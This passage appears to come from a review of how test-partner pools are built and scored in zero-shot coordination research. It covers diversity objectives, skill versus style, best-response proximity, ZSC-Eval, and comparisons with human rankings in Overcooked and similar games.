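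The conventions must also be about equally easy to learn. Hu and colleagues give a reason to expect this in symmetric games. If swapping the names of some actions and states leaves the game unchanged, and the learning method cannot tell them apart, training must reach each renamed version of a solution with the same probability. Four landmarks on a circle are close to this symmetric case, and the 20 agents in that experiment spread out roughly as expected.

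Kitchen layouts are usually not symmetric. If the pots are slightly nearer by the clockwise route, early random play will produce more soups that way, and most runs may learn to go clockwise. Clockwise and anticlockwise play might earn the same score after training but still have very different probabilities of being learned. A tester can't work out these probabilities from the rules of the game and has to look at what the runs do.

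A small number of runs can miss some conventions. If ten seeds all produce cooks that move clockwise, we can be 95% confident only that other conventions appear in fewer than 26% of runs. The scores of individual pairings are more informative than their average. Wolski and colleagues found that cross-play scores tend to form clusters, and they recommend using enough seeds to find every cluster.

Weak agents can distort the average across pairings. In one implementation, Wolski and colleagues found that three of the eight seeds had produced noticeably weaker agents. When every agent plays every other, those three take part in 18 of the 28 pairings, so the average could suggest widespread disagreement when the problem is that three agents play badly. The 28 pairings are also not 28 independent observations, because each agent appears in seven of them. Wolski and colleagues used each seed in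 only one pairing per implementation when estimating uncertainty.

Wolski and colleagues cite a finding by Forkel and colleagues that a training bonus for unpredictable actions can change how well agents from separate runs play together. Two laboratories that use the same game and number of seeds but different bonuses could therefore get pools that differ in diversity.

### Whether training reduces diversity

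These results seem to conflict with Xue and colleagues' warning that initial diversity may shrink during training. If untrained networks choose actions with nearly equal probability, they have almost no diversity in behaviour to lose. Training then makes each agent favour particular actions more strongly, and agents that come to favour different actions behave less alike.

The warning makes more sense for networks that always take the highest-scoring action. Their action divergence can start close to its maximum, and it falls once they learn to make soup because the task leads them to take the same action in many states. The pool may still become a more useful test, since a cook that moves clockwise needs a different teammate from one that moves anti-clockwise, while two cooks pushing against walls may not need different teammates.

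It also matters whether the agents train together. In Xue and colleagues' method, MAZE, agents keep changing partners. An agent that can follow only one convention loses points whenever its partner follows another, so training pushes the whole population towards a single convention. Agents that train separately with their own copies aren't pushed this way. The warning is therefore a good reason to check for convergence in a population that trains together, but it doesn't show that separate seeds will converge.

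### What explicit diversity objectives add

When seeds are independent, later runs often repeat conventions that earlier runs found. If there are four equally likely conventions, finding them all takes 8.3 runs on average. If their probabilities are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, it takes about 18. A method that steers each new partner away from the conventions already found could, at best, find all four in four runs. CoMeDi tries to do this by penalising cross-play.

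MEP works less directly, by rewarding the entropy of the population's average policy. Teiletche and colleagues point out that this entropy is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the members' policies plus the members' average entropy. The bonus can therefore rise because members act differently from one another or because each member acts more randomly. This may be one reason MEP can leave near-copies in the pool.

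Teiletche and colleagues tested whether these methods help an ego agent. They trained ego agents with populations from four methods, then paired them with scripted partners that were new to all of them. In the foraging game, agents often need to combine their strength to collect food. In the predator–prey game, they can catch small prey alone or large prey together. The table shows the average team scores.

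| Source of training partners | Four landmarks (maximum 2) | Foraging | Predator–prey | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with different seeds | 1.01 | 0.81 | 1.21 | 63 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 0.93 | 0.80 | 1.27 | 41 |
| MEP | 1.45 | 0.72 | 1.30 | 34 |
| CoMeDi | 1.56 | 0.59 | 1.02 | 86 |

The diversity objectives helped most with four landmarks, where partners differ mainly in which of several equally good meeting points they choose. The effect was even larger in the worst pairing, where ego agents trained with self-play or Fictitious Co-Play partners scored 0 and those trained with CoMeDi averaged 1.40. In foraging, both diversity methods did worse than random seeds alone. The Overcooked scores varied too much between training runs to rank the methods firmly. CoMeDi also trains its ego agent differently, so its results don't depend only on its partners.

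Adding training partners helps only if they differ from one another. In another Overcooked experiment, Teiletche and colleagues kept the training pool at eight partners but varied the number of distinct ones from one to eight, filling the remaining places with copies. A language model had written the partners as programs. With only one or two distinct partners, every ego agent scored close to zero with at least one test partner. With three, the worst score rose sharply.

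## Why diversity is needed at low and at high skill

A partner's style is how it plays, including the conventions it follows. Its skill is how well a team can do with it when the teammate plays the best response. Partners with the same style can differ in skill. For example, some clockwise cooks are quick and others clumsy, and the same is true of anti-clockwise cooks. The second premise of Wang and colleagues' argument is that partners with different behaviour don't make a diverse test pool unless they also perform well.

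### Separating skill from style

The skill of a partner $\pi'$ is $J(BR(\pi'), \pi')$. Its self-play score can be very different. For example, a cook that only carries onions scores 0 with a copy of itself, however well it does with a partner who serves.

Wang and colleagues write that diversity should go beyond "low level behaviors" and also requires "a high level performance". Low-level behaviour means single actions, such as a step to the left, rather than larger patterns, such as who carries the onions. It doesn't mean unskilled play, since two experts who take slightly different routes to the same pot differ only in low-level behaviour.

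The table below places the partners discussed so far by skill and style.

| Skill | One style | Several styles |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | Untrained networks | Almost empty |
| Partial | Half-trained checkpoints of one run | Half-trained checkpoints of runs that learned different conventions |
| High | Finished agents that share a convention | Finished agents that follow different conventions |

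The top right cell is almost empty because low skill limits how much style can matter. No pair can score below zero in the original Overcooked game. If the ego agent plays the best response to partner $i$ when its partner is actually $j$, the number of points it loses is therefore at most the skill of partner $j$:

$$\Delta_{ij} = J(BR(\pi_j), \pi_j) - J(BR(\pi_i), \pi_j) \leq J(BR(\pi_j), \pi_j).$$

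If nobody can earn more than 7 points with an untrained network in forced coordination, choosing the wrong response loses at most 7 points. With an expert who makes 200 points possible, it could lose 200. This supports the second premise even if untrained networks behave very differently from one another. In kitchens where one player can cook alone, the limit is higher, but most of the score comes from solo work, which is a good response to almost any idle partner.

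Adding checkpoints from a single run gives a pool more levels of skill but few new ways of playing. Teiletche and colleagues found that self-play populations concentrated on fetching onions whether or not they included earlier checkpoints. Ego agents trained with the checkpoints took an average of 1.2 soups out of the pot per test game and served 0.7, but they never put an onion in. Like the agents trained without checkpoints, they scored zero with their worst test partner. Adding checkpoints raised the score with the worst partner from 0.71 to 0.73 in the foraging game and from 1.04 to 1.07 in the predator–prey game, well within the variation between runs.

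Strouse and colleagues, by contrast, found that checkpoints helped a lot. The two results are compatible because the tests were different. Many of the test partners in the Strouse study were weak or half-trained, while Teiletche and colleagues used scripted partners that preferred different jobs. Training with partners at several skill levels can prepare an agent for weak partners without preparing it for partners that prefer different jobs.

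A checkpoint can still differ in style from the finished agent. If a run learns to carry onions before it learns to serve soup, its halfway checkpoint is in effect an onion specialist. But most runs probably learn these jobs in a similar order, since agents can't serve soup until one of them has filled a pot. Their halfway checkpoints would then all be the same kind of specialist.

### What weak and skilled partners test

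Imagine three ego agents in a ring-shaped kitchen. The first ignores its partner, cooks alone and earns 80 points with any partner. The second always walks clockwise and leaves half the jobs to its partner. It earns 200 points with a clockwise expert, but nothing with an anti-clockwise expert or a beginner. The third watches its partner, walks in the same direction and does the jobs its partner leaves undone. It earns 80 points with a beginner and 190 with either expert.

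The first and third agents tie when the test pool has only beginners, and the second agent wins when it has only clockwise experts. The third agent's advantage shows up only when the pool has experts of both kinds, and its ability to compensate for a weak partner shows up only when the pool also has beginners.

A pool may also need weak partners with different styles. An agent could cope with fast anti-clockwise cooks and slow clockwise ones, but fail with slow anti-clockwise cooks because their hesitant steps give fewer clues about where they are going. Testing skill and style separately would miss this failure.

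An experiment in *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) suggests that practice with unreliable partners doesn't help an agent recognise conventions. In one game, two players repeatedly choose actions and score when their choices match. One agent trained with ordinary self-play partners, and another trained with copies of those partners that sometimes acted at random, as a substitute for checkpoints. When all conventions were worth the same number of points, the first agent got 77.5% of the possible score with new partners that each followed a fixed convention, and the second got 61.3%. In a game about meeting at landmarks, the two agents' scores were within three percentage points of each other.

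Skilled partners can also differ in how flexible they are. In a later version of the paper, Sriraman and colleagues give the example of a professional kitchen in which some cooks can switch to a better division of the work and others can't. A newcomer who always fits in with the current arrangement will never find out which cooks can switch.

One test of this used a version of the landmark game in which some landmarks were worth more than others. With partners that always went to one landmark, agents from all four training methods scored between 93% and 96% of the possible total. With partners that could adapt to several landmarks, the ConventionPlay agent scored 89% and the others between 74% and 81%. The ConventionPlay agent had learned to head for a valuable landmark first and see whether its partner followed. A test pool made up entirely of inflexible experts would have almost hidden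 this difference.

Some methods teach the ego agent to judge its partner's skill. *PECAN* (Lou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) divided training partners into low, medium and high groups, using initial, middle and final checkpoints. It trained a classifier to identify a partner's group from earlier games, and the ego agent used the result to choose its actions. It also made new partners by averaging the action probabilities of several partners in the same group, with random weights. This probably adds little variety to the low group, which consists of untrained networks. If they all give every action nearly the same probability, any average of them will too.

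### Scores relative to the best response

A low score can mean that the ego agent played badly or that nobody could have done much better with that partner. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues divide the ego agent's score by the score of an approximate best response to the same partner:

$$\rho_i = \frac{J(\pi, \pi_i)}{J(\widehat{BR}(\pi_i), \pi_i)}.$$

They call the combined result for all partners best-response proximity. It can rank two agents in the opposite order from their average scores, as in this invented example:

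| | Score with weak partner | Score with expert | Average score | Average proximity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | 10 | 200 | 105 | 1.00 |
| Agent A | 8 | 100 | 54 | 0.65 |
| Agent B | 2 | 120 | 61 | 0.40 |

Agent B has the higher average score, but agent A has the higher proximity, because it earns 80% of what is possible with the weak partner and 50% with the expert. Agent B earns 20% and 60%. We can see where the disagreement comes from by writing the average score in terms of the ratios:

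$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} J(\pi, \pi_i) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} J(\widehat{BR}(\pi_i), \pi_i)\,\rho_i.$$

The average score gives the expert 20 times as much weight as the weak partner, while proximity gives them equal weight. The better measure depends on the purpose of the test. If the two partners are equally common in practice and the goal is to make as much soup as possible, agent B is the better choice. Proximity is more useful for testing whether an agent makes good use of every kind of partner, including those with whom it can achieve little.

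Subtracting each score from the best-response score would not change the ranking. Agent A falls short by 51 points on average and agent B by 44, so B still leads. The best-response scores are the same for every ego agent, so ranking by average shortfall always gives the same order as ranking by average score.

The two measures often agree. Wang and colleagues also tested seven training methods in a simulated football game, where three attackers try to score against a defender and a goalkeeper. Apart from ties, the methods ranked in the same order by goals as by proximity.

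The ratio becomes unstable when the best response scores close to zero. Suppose the best response averages 4 points with a weak partner, and the ego agent plays 50 games with that partner, as in the Overcooked tests by Wang and colleagues. One extra soup adds 0.4 points to the ego agent's average and 0.1 to the ratio. With an expert partner, where the best response averages 200 points, the same soup adds only 0.002 to the ratio. If the best response makes no soup at all, the ratio is undefined. The ratio is also meaningless in games with negative scores, such as the spacecraft game used by Simmons and colleagues, where a crash costs 100 points.

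Wang and colleagues combine the ratios using the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the results and averages the rest. This limits the effect of a few unstable ratios, but it can hide serious failures. If an agent has a proximity of 0.9 with 15 partners and 0 with the other five, the ordinary average is 0.675, but the interquartile mean is 0.9. An agent that fails completely with a rare convention could therefore get the same result as one that handles it well. Teiletche and colleagues report the score with the worst partner, which would reveal such a failure.

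### Results with expert and moderate partners

Wang and colleagues used proximity to compare how well agents worked with expert and moderate test partners, meaning those above and below the median self-play score. The ego agents had lower proximity with experts than with moderate partners, and enlarging the training population helped less with experts. The researchers suggest that current training methods don't produce enough different kinds of expert, even in large populations.

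Part of the drop in proximity with experts would occur for any agent that ignores its partner. Suppose an agent always earns 80 points by cooking alone. If the best response to its partner earns 100, its proximity is 0.8. If the partner is an expert and the best response earns 200, the same play has a proximity of only 0.4. Skilled partners are therefore useful in a test because they reveal which agents don't cooperate.

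The makeup of the training population may also explain why adding partners helped less with experts. In Fictitious Co-Play, only a third of the added partners are fully trained, and some of those repeat conventions already in the population.

The way the researchers split the partners makes the result harder to interpret. Some partners were trained with a penalty of 20 points for every onion they took from the dispenser. A soup needs three onions and earns at most 20 points, so these partners have good reason to leave the onions to a teammate. Two copies of such a partner would make no soup, which puts it in the moderate half even if it works very well with a teammate who brings onions. The comparison is therefore partly between partners that can do every job and partners that specialise. Splitting the partners by their best responses' scores would test the effect of skill more directly,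 and it could make the gap larger or smaller.

### The lowest skill worth testing

Researchers disagree about how weak the weakest partners should be. Strouse and colleagues included untrained networks in both training and testing, and Lou and colleagues also trained with them. In *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) chose checkpoints that earned 35%, 70% and 100% of the best checkpoint's reward, because they assumed that people have at least basic skill.

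Wang, Chen and colleagues used partners to produce training data, not to test an ego agent. Their model learned from the recorded games to predict an AI cook's next moves, so that a human teammate could see them in advance on the screen. Leaving out untrained networks makes sense for that purpose if people rarely create the situations that such networks create. But the figure of 35% is based on an assumption about people rather than a measurement of how well they play.

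In the ZSC-Eval toolkit, Wang and colleagues remove any main candidate that can't complete a single delivery with its best response. For each partner they select, they then add an earlier checkpoint that scores about half as much as the finished version when each plays with the finished version's best response. The checkpoint could therefore score lower because it is less skilled or because it plays in a way that doesn't suit that teammate.

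"Beginner" can also mean different things in different studies. In *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026) varied the style of the partners in their pool with a training objective based on Jensen–Shannon divergence, and their skill with early, intermediate and final checkpoints, which they describe as ranging from beginner to expert. In the forced coordination kitchen, their ego agent averaged 44.25 points over the three stages, with a standard deviation of 3.87 between them, so it must have averaged at least 38 points, or nearly two soups per game, with its worst stage. In Xue and colleagues' study, no agent averaged more than 7.3 points in that kitchen when paired with an untrained network, so the early checkpoints had evidently learned much of the task already.

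Teiletche and colleagues suggest a different limit, based on whether a behaviour is plausible. They had a language model grade proposed partners partly on whether a real player might act that way. They worry that incoherent partners can teach an ego agent to compensate in ways that are useless or harmful with realistic partners. By this standard, the pool could include a partner who scores nothing because the controls are confusing and they stand still, but might exclude a network that changes direction at random on every step, even if it occasionally helps to make a soup.

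The two approaches lead to different pools, and the choice between them depends partly on whether human beginners behave like untrained networks.

### Whether beginners resemble untrained networks

People usually begin a game with some idea of what to do, because they can read the instructions, recognise an onion and see when their way is blocked. Ahmad and colleagues had people recruited online play with two trained agents. In forced coordination, the 24 who finished both sessions averaged 20 points with one agent and 35 with the other. Both averages are well above the best one with an untrained network in the Xue study. The comparison is rough because the ego agents differed, and a few people may have contributed almost nothing despite these averages.

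In a study by Simmons and colleagues, twenty people who were new to the spacecraft game each played ten rounds alone. They held the main engine on for an average of 562 milliseconds at a time and pressed the side thrusters 0.94 times per second. We calculate that an untrained network that gave every setting the same probability on each of the game's 50 frames per second would hold the main engine on for only 40 milliseconds at a time and start about 22 side-thruster presses per second. An untrained network that always took the highest-scoring action might instead hold one setting for a long time, but it would not have learned how to land.

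The noisy partners that Mon-Williams and colleagues used retain some skill at the task. A competent one might act at random on 5% of steps and an incompetent one on 95%. If the random choice is equally likely to be any of the six actions, the competent partner takes its intended action on about 96% of steps and the incompetent one on about 21%. A uniformly random player would take any given action on about 17% of steps, only slightly less often than the incompetent partner takes its intended one.

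Beginners also make systematic mistakes. A person who thinks a soup needs two onions will stop after the second every time, while a noisy expert will eventually add the third. An ego agent could respond to the person's mistake by always adding the last onion. The noisy expert's mistakes follow no pattern, so the agent can only be ready to step in.

Mon-Williams and colleagues also weakened partners by slowing them down. They set one waiting time between actions for preparing ingredients and another for serving soup, so a partner could be fast at one job and slow at the other. The ego agent could choose which job its partner did, and it learned to give new partners more of the work they were faster at. When the researchers replaced the partner halfway through a game with one that had the opposite strengths, soup production fell and then recovered. Skill is therefore not always a single quantity,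 since two partners with the same overall ability may need teammates with opposite strengths if they are good at different jobs.

A third approach gives partners some of the limits of human perception and movement. Simmons and colleagues delayed what each partner saw by about 80 to 110 milliseconds and its key presses by a further 60 to 80. After each action, the partner had to wait 120 to 150 milliseconds before starting the next. It also could not detect small changes in speed and tilt. The limits varied between partners, and each learned to fly as well as it could within its own.

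The researchers compared 22 features of how people and agents played, such as how long they pressed each control. They summarised the differences as a distance that is 0 when two groups play identically. People were 4.12 away from the limited agents and 7.41 from agents without limits. Two random halves of the human group were 1.19 apart on average, so even the limited agents played quite differently from people. The limited agents pressed the side thrusters 1.62 times per second, much closer to the human rate of 0.94 than the unlimited agents' 6.12. But they corrected a tilt in 131 milliseconds, compared with 286 for people, and left the controls alone less often.

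These partners are perhaps most like experienced players with ordinary reflexes. They have practised until they can manage their delays, whereas a beginner has the same delays and also doesn't know the game. A realistic pool might need both kinds, because an ego agent can help a slow partner by acting early but may need to take over a confused partner's job.

Every ego agent in the study scored lowest with the limited partners. The Fictitious Co-Play agent averaged about 183 points with them and 280 with new partners made by its own method. Scores also varied far more from one limited partner to another, with a standard deviation above 100 points for every ego agent, compared with 7 to 29 in the other pools. This could mean the limited partners need different teammates, or that some of them fly too badly for any teammate to land the craft. Training a best response to each partner would show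 how much of the variation comes from skill alone, but the researchers didn't do this.

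## Whether a pool stands for the partners met in use

Wang and colleagues conclude that untrained partners poorly represent the partners an agent will meet in use, because the pool lacks diversity. That reasoning holds if the real partners vary in ways that matter to a teammate. If every cook in a restaurant has learned to walk clockwise, though, a pool of ten clockwise cooks is a fair test. A diverse pool can also be unrepresentative, because it can leave out a common kind of partner or include every kind in the wrong proportions.

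### Missing partners and wrong proportions

Suppose that a share $q_k$ of deployment-time partners are of type $k$, while that type makes up a share $p_k$ of the pool. If the ego agent averages $J_k$ points with partners of type $k$, the pool's average differs from the true one by

$$\sum_k (p_k - q_k)\,J_k.$$

The table gives invented scores for two agents in a ring-shaped kitchen. In use, 70% of their partners are clockwise experts, 10% are anti-clockwise experts and 20% are beginners. The balanced pool has equal numbers of each.

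| Ego agent | Clockwise experts | Anti-clockwise experts | Beginners | Average in use | Average in balanced pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clockwise only | 190 | 0 | 80 | 149 | 90 |
| Flexible | 150 | 150 | 80 | 136 | 127 |

The balanced pool contains every type of partner, but the agent that scores higher with it would make less soup in this kitchen. A tester who knows the real share of each type can correct this by recording a separate score for each type and weighting the scores by those shares. This doesn't work for a type missing from the pool, because there is no score to weight. A diverse pool makes such omissions less likely, but the tester still has to get the weights from elsewhere.

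In ZSC-Eval, Wang and colleagues select partners by best-response diversity so that common behaviours among the candidates don't dominate the test. Their pool can therefore cover many kinds of partner, but its proportions aren't meant to match how often an agent will meet each kind.

### How ZSC-Eval builds its pool

Wang and colleagues assume that a reward function can express whatever a deployment-time partner wants. In Overcooked, they build the pool in five steps:

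1. The designer lists events in the game and the weights each may carry. Taking a dish from the dispenser, for example, can cost a partner 20 points, earn it 10 or count for nothing. The ordinary reward for a soup counts either in full or at a tenth of its value.
2. The program draws a combination of weights at random, with at most three events counting.
3. Two networks learn together. The partner receives the altered reward, and its teammate receives only the ordinary one, so the teammate learns an approximate best response.
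4. The program discards pairs that can't deliver a soup and selects a subset whose best responses differ.
5. It adds weaker checkpoints of the selected partners and trains best responses for the final pool, to serve as a standard for the ego agent's scores.

With the ordinary soup reward at full value, the altered reward is

$$r_w(s,a) = r(s,a) + \sum_j w_j\,\phi_j(s,a),$$

where $r$ is the ordinary reward, $\phi_j$ is 1 when event $j$ occurs and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the weight of that event. Keeping $r$ in the sum gives the partner a reason to make soup and not to sabotage the game.

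A partner that earns 10 points for every dish it takes and only 2 for a delivered soup may learn to take a dish, put it on a counter and go back for another. A good teammate would then use those dishes and concentrate on cooking. Ordinary self-play does not reward this habit, so extra seeds would be unlikely to produce it.

The listed weights allow 548 different rewards if the limit of three doesn't count the value of a soup. Wang and colleagues trained at most 194 candidates per kitchen and kept 20 or 30 partners for the test. Many of the missing combinations would probably have led to similar behaviour.

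A more serious gap is that the events can describe which jobs a partner prefers, but not where, when or in what order it does them. No weight rewards walking clockwise, and the weights for moving and for using the counters are always zero. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the random seed may therefore still determine which way each partner walks.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to choose the events by hand, that no list is likely to be complete, and that the resulting partners may not fully represent those met in use. Wang, Chuang and colleagues used the same approach to test their CooT agent and had to change the list for some kitchens. In one, the partner couldn't reach the serving area, so they rewarded it for handling onions and dishes instead. Simmons and colleagues object more generally that rewards designed to force diversity reflect the designer's biases and push agents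 into artificial niches.

Wang and colleagues suggest that language models could write the rewards. Teiletche and colleagues tried this and found that partners often failed to behave as intended. They gave a language model descriptions of behaviours, and it wrote either a reward for training each partner or the partner's policy as a program. The same model then judged whether recorded games matched the description. On average, 43% matched when the partners had learned from rewards and 66% when they were programs. In the foraging game, the figures were 13% and 61%. A pool built from varied descriptions can therefore still lack the behaviours its designer asked for.

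### How well the rankings matched people's

To check their pool against people, Wang and colleagues recruited 152 participants through a university platform and got valid data from 145. Each person played one 400-step game with each of seven agents in two kitchens, coordination ring and counter circuit. The order was random, and participants could tell the agents apart only by the colour of their hats.

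The researchers then compared how five training methods ranked with people and with three simulated pools. One method, COLE, keeps adding new strategies to a population to improve how well its members coordinate. The last column gives Spearman's rank correlation with the human ranking, where 1 means identical orders and −1 means opposite ones.

| Kitchen and test partners | HSP | MEP | Fictitious Co-Play | COLE | Self-play | Correlation |
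|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coordination ring** | | | | | | |
| People | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | – |
| ZSC-Eval pool | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Human proxies | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Self-play agents | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.70 |
| **Counter circuit** | | | | | | |
| People | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | – |
| ZSC-Eval pool | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Human proxies | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.60 |
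| Self-play agents | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.10 |

For $n$ methods whose ranks differ by $d_i$, the correlation is

$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

In counter circuit, HSP ranked first with people and fourth with self-play agents, and COLE did the reverse. The other three methods ranked the same with both kinds of partner. The squared rank differences add up to $9 + 9 = 18$, so Spearman's $r_s = 1 - 108/120 = 0.10$.

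With only five methods, high correlations can easily arise by chance. Of the 120 possible orders, five correlate at 0.90 or more with any given ranking, so the two-sided p-value for 0.90 is 10/120, or about 0.08. For a perfect match it is about 0.02. In coordination ring, the ZSC-Eval pool and the human proxies produced the same ranking, so the evidence that ZSC-Eval predicts people better than the proxies do comes entirely from counter circuit, where the proxies' ranking had HSP and MEP swapped.

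Plain self-play came last in every row, which raises all the correlations. A pool that ranked self-play last and ordered the other four methods at random would score 0.50 on average. Without self-play, the correlations in coordination ring are 0.80 for ZSC-Eval, 0.80 for the proxies and 0.40 for self-play agents. In counter circuit they are 1.00, 0.20 and −0.80.

The negative figure comes largely from COLE, which ranks much higher with self-play agents than with people in both kitchens. The *JaxAHT* study may help to explain this, as it found that COLE did best with partners trained in the ordinary way to maximise the team's score, and suggested that COLE's own training partners are similar. A test pool made by varying seeds may therefore favour methods that trained with agents like those in the pool. With four methods, though, a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.80 arises by chance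 one time in three.

ZSC-Eval has a similar problem with HSP, which makes its training partners in much the same way as ZSC-Eval makes its test partners. HSP ranked one place higher with the pool than with people in coordination ring and in the same place in counter circuit, so this comparison shows little sign of bias. But HSP came first in 48% of the rankings in the researchers' wider benchmark, where the similarity between its training partners and the test partners may have helped it.

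This comparison didn't include untrained partners, so it can't show that they predict human results worse than the other pools do. Even if it had included them, a high correlation might not have meant much. In Xue and colleagues' study, self-play scored lowest with the untrained partner in three of four kitchens. If self-play had also scored lowest with untrained partners here, the correlation could have reached about 0.50 even if the other four methods had all scored the same with them.

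The human results may not apply to everyone an agent could meet. The participants were aged 18 to 35, and nearly half had played the commercial game. Both kitchens are ring-shaped, so the comparison doesn't show how well the pools predict human results when the players work in separate rooms.

### A less favourable comparison

Wang, Chuang and colleagues also tested agents with both people and simulated partners in coordination ring. Their CooT agent chooses its actions using a record of its last five games with the same partner. In the human study, 36 people each played eight games in a row with CooT and with agents trained by MEP, HSP and behaviour cloning.

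The table ranks the agents by their average scores with people and with three sets of simulated partners, one selected for best-response diversity and two drawn at random. We calculated the correlations from these ranks.

| Ego agent | People | Selected set | First random set | Second random set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooT | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| MEP | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Behaviour cloning | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
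| HSP | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Correlation with people | – | −0.40 | −0.20 | 0.80 |

HSP came first with the selected partners and last with people, so the result doesn't support the idea that such a pool predicts which agent people will do best with. It also doesn't show that the simulated test predicts the opposite of human results. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.40, and with four agents, a correlation at least that far from zero arises by chance three times in four. The three highest scores with the selected set were also within three points of one another, and treating them as tied changes the correlation to 0.26.

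Wang, Chuang and colleagues describe the agents' relative performance as stable across the three sets, but the ranking changes enough to move the correlation with people from −0.40 to 0.80. A tester with only one set would not know whether to trust its result.

Comparing sets is still a good way to check whether a result depends on which partners happened to be drawn. But even perfect agreement between the sets would not show that the pool represents people, because all three came from candidates with the same kind of reward and could lack the same kinds of partner.

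People may also differ from these partners in that they can learn from one game to the next, while each simulated partner kept the same policy for all 50 games. One participant wrote that CooT blocked the way at first but cooperated better later. A change like this could come from the agent, the person or both, and partners with fixed policies can't reproduce the person's part in it.

The two human studies do agree that MEP did better than HSP with people in coordination ring. MEP also ranked above HSP with the ZSC-Eval pool, but below it with two of the three sets in the CooT study. More comparisons between human and pool rankings would help. Simmons and colleagues have designed a study in which people play the spacecraft game with agents from several training methods, to compare the human ranking with the one from cross-play.

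### The partners in recent tests

Recent studies choose their test partners in different ways. Teiletche and colleagues fixed the habits of their scripted test partners in advance and hid them from the language models that wrote the training partners, so information about the test couldn't leak into training.

The Overcooked test used four partners, weighted equally, and two of them did nothing but fetch dishes and serve soup. Ego agents trained with seed-varied self-play partners scored zero with those two and averaged 63 points overall, so they must have averaged about 126 with the other two. If partners that only handled dishes and soup made up a tenth of those met in use, the same agents would average about 113. The researchers tested only with synthetic partners and say that a study with people is still needed.

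The JaxAHT suite is broader, with scripted, trained and human-based partners. In Overcooked, the human-based partners imitate the players in games that Carroll and colleagues recorded. For the foraging game, the JaxAHT researchers collected 1,299 new games from 180 people. The researchers weight all partners in the suite equally, which they describe as common practice.

JaxAHT also tuned each method on a separate group of partners, none of which appeared in the final test. However, three of the methods that produced test partners, including CoMeDi, were also among those being ranked, so an agent trained with CoMeDi partners met new partners of the same kind in the test. No method came first on every task, and a test with only one kind of partner could easily have produced a different winner.

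Jing and colleagues' ego agents learned from games with trained partners, but in the main tests they played only with four families of scripted partners. The researchers confirmed that the scripted partners acted very differently from the trained ones. This makes the test hard, but the scripted partners may also be unlike anyone the agents will meet in use.

One family can also strongly affect an average in their results. In a cramped kitchen that the ego agents had not seen in training, a random agent averaged 4.3 points and a model trained on records of other agents' learning averaged 0.8. The whole difference came from the most self-sufficient family, with which the random agent scored 17.9 and the trained model 3.3. With the other three families, the random agent scored about −0.2 and the trained model about −0.1. Whether the random agent looks better therefore depends on how many highly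 self-sufficient partners the pool contains.

Wang, Chuang and colleagues used ten partners in most kitchens, all fully trained. They left out the half-trained checkpoints that ZSC-Eval adds, which avoided differences caused by unfinished training but also removed a source of weaker partners. In three of the five kitchens, the pool included a partner with whom even the trained best response scored zero. They excluded these partners when calculating scores relative to the best response.

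None of these studies has data on how common each kind of partner will be in use. Reporting a separate score for each kind would at least let readers apply their own weights.

### Untrained partners as a stress test

A defender of untrained partners could reply that such partners don't need to represent anyone. Engineers crash cars into concrete blocks to see what happens in a severe collision, whether or not drivers often hit concrete blocks. A tester could likewise use an untrained partner to see whether an agent keeps working when its partner contributes almost nothing.

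This is a good defence of the test, but not of how Strouse and colleagues and Xue and colleagues described it. Both groups used untrained networks to stand for unskilled players without measuring how closely the two resemble each other. Wang and colleagues' objection applies to that use, but not to a tester who claims only that an agent can or can't cope with a partner that acts almost at random.

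A stress test needs its own score, because averaging it with other results can reverse a ranking. In Xue and colleagues' asymmetric advantages kitchen, the MAZE agent led the self-play agent by 43.8 points with an untrained partner and trailed it by 30 with a self-play partner. If untrained partners have a weight of $u$ in the average, MAZE leads when

$$43.8\,u > 30\,(1-u),$$

which means when $u$ is above about 0.41. With equal weights MAZE comes out ahead, and with one untrained partner in four the self-play agent does. Two separate scores would show that one agent copes better with a useless partner and the other works better with a competent one.

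The tester should also say which ego agents were trained with partners like those in the test. These include agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play and by E3T, another method that Wang and colleagues tested. E3T trains the ego agent with a partner that mixes the agent's own policy with random actions, in equal parts in their version. Both methods have an advantage in the test over one that trains only with competent partners.

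A low score doesn't necessarily rule an agent out. An agent that waits for its partner to bring onions may fail with an untrained network but still work well with everyone who does. How much the failure matters depends on how often real partners stop contributing, for example because they are confused or have left the keyboard.

Other stress tests use competent partners. Wang, Chuang and colleagues let CooT play several games with one partner, then replaced it with another that had a different habit. One partner disliked standing still, one liked it and one avoided taking dishes. Over the six possible switches, CooT needed between one and six games to reach the score it normally got with the new partner, with an average of 3.67. This result is useful even if people don't change habits in exactly this way, because it measures how quickly the agent recovers from a sudden change. An untrained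 partner can't test that because it has no useful habit to adapt to.
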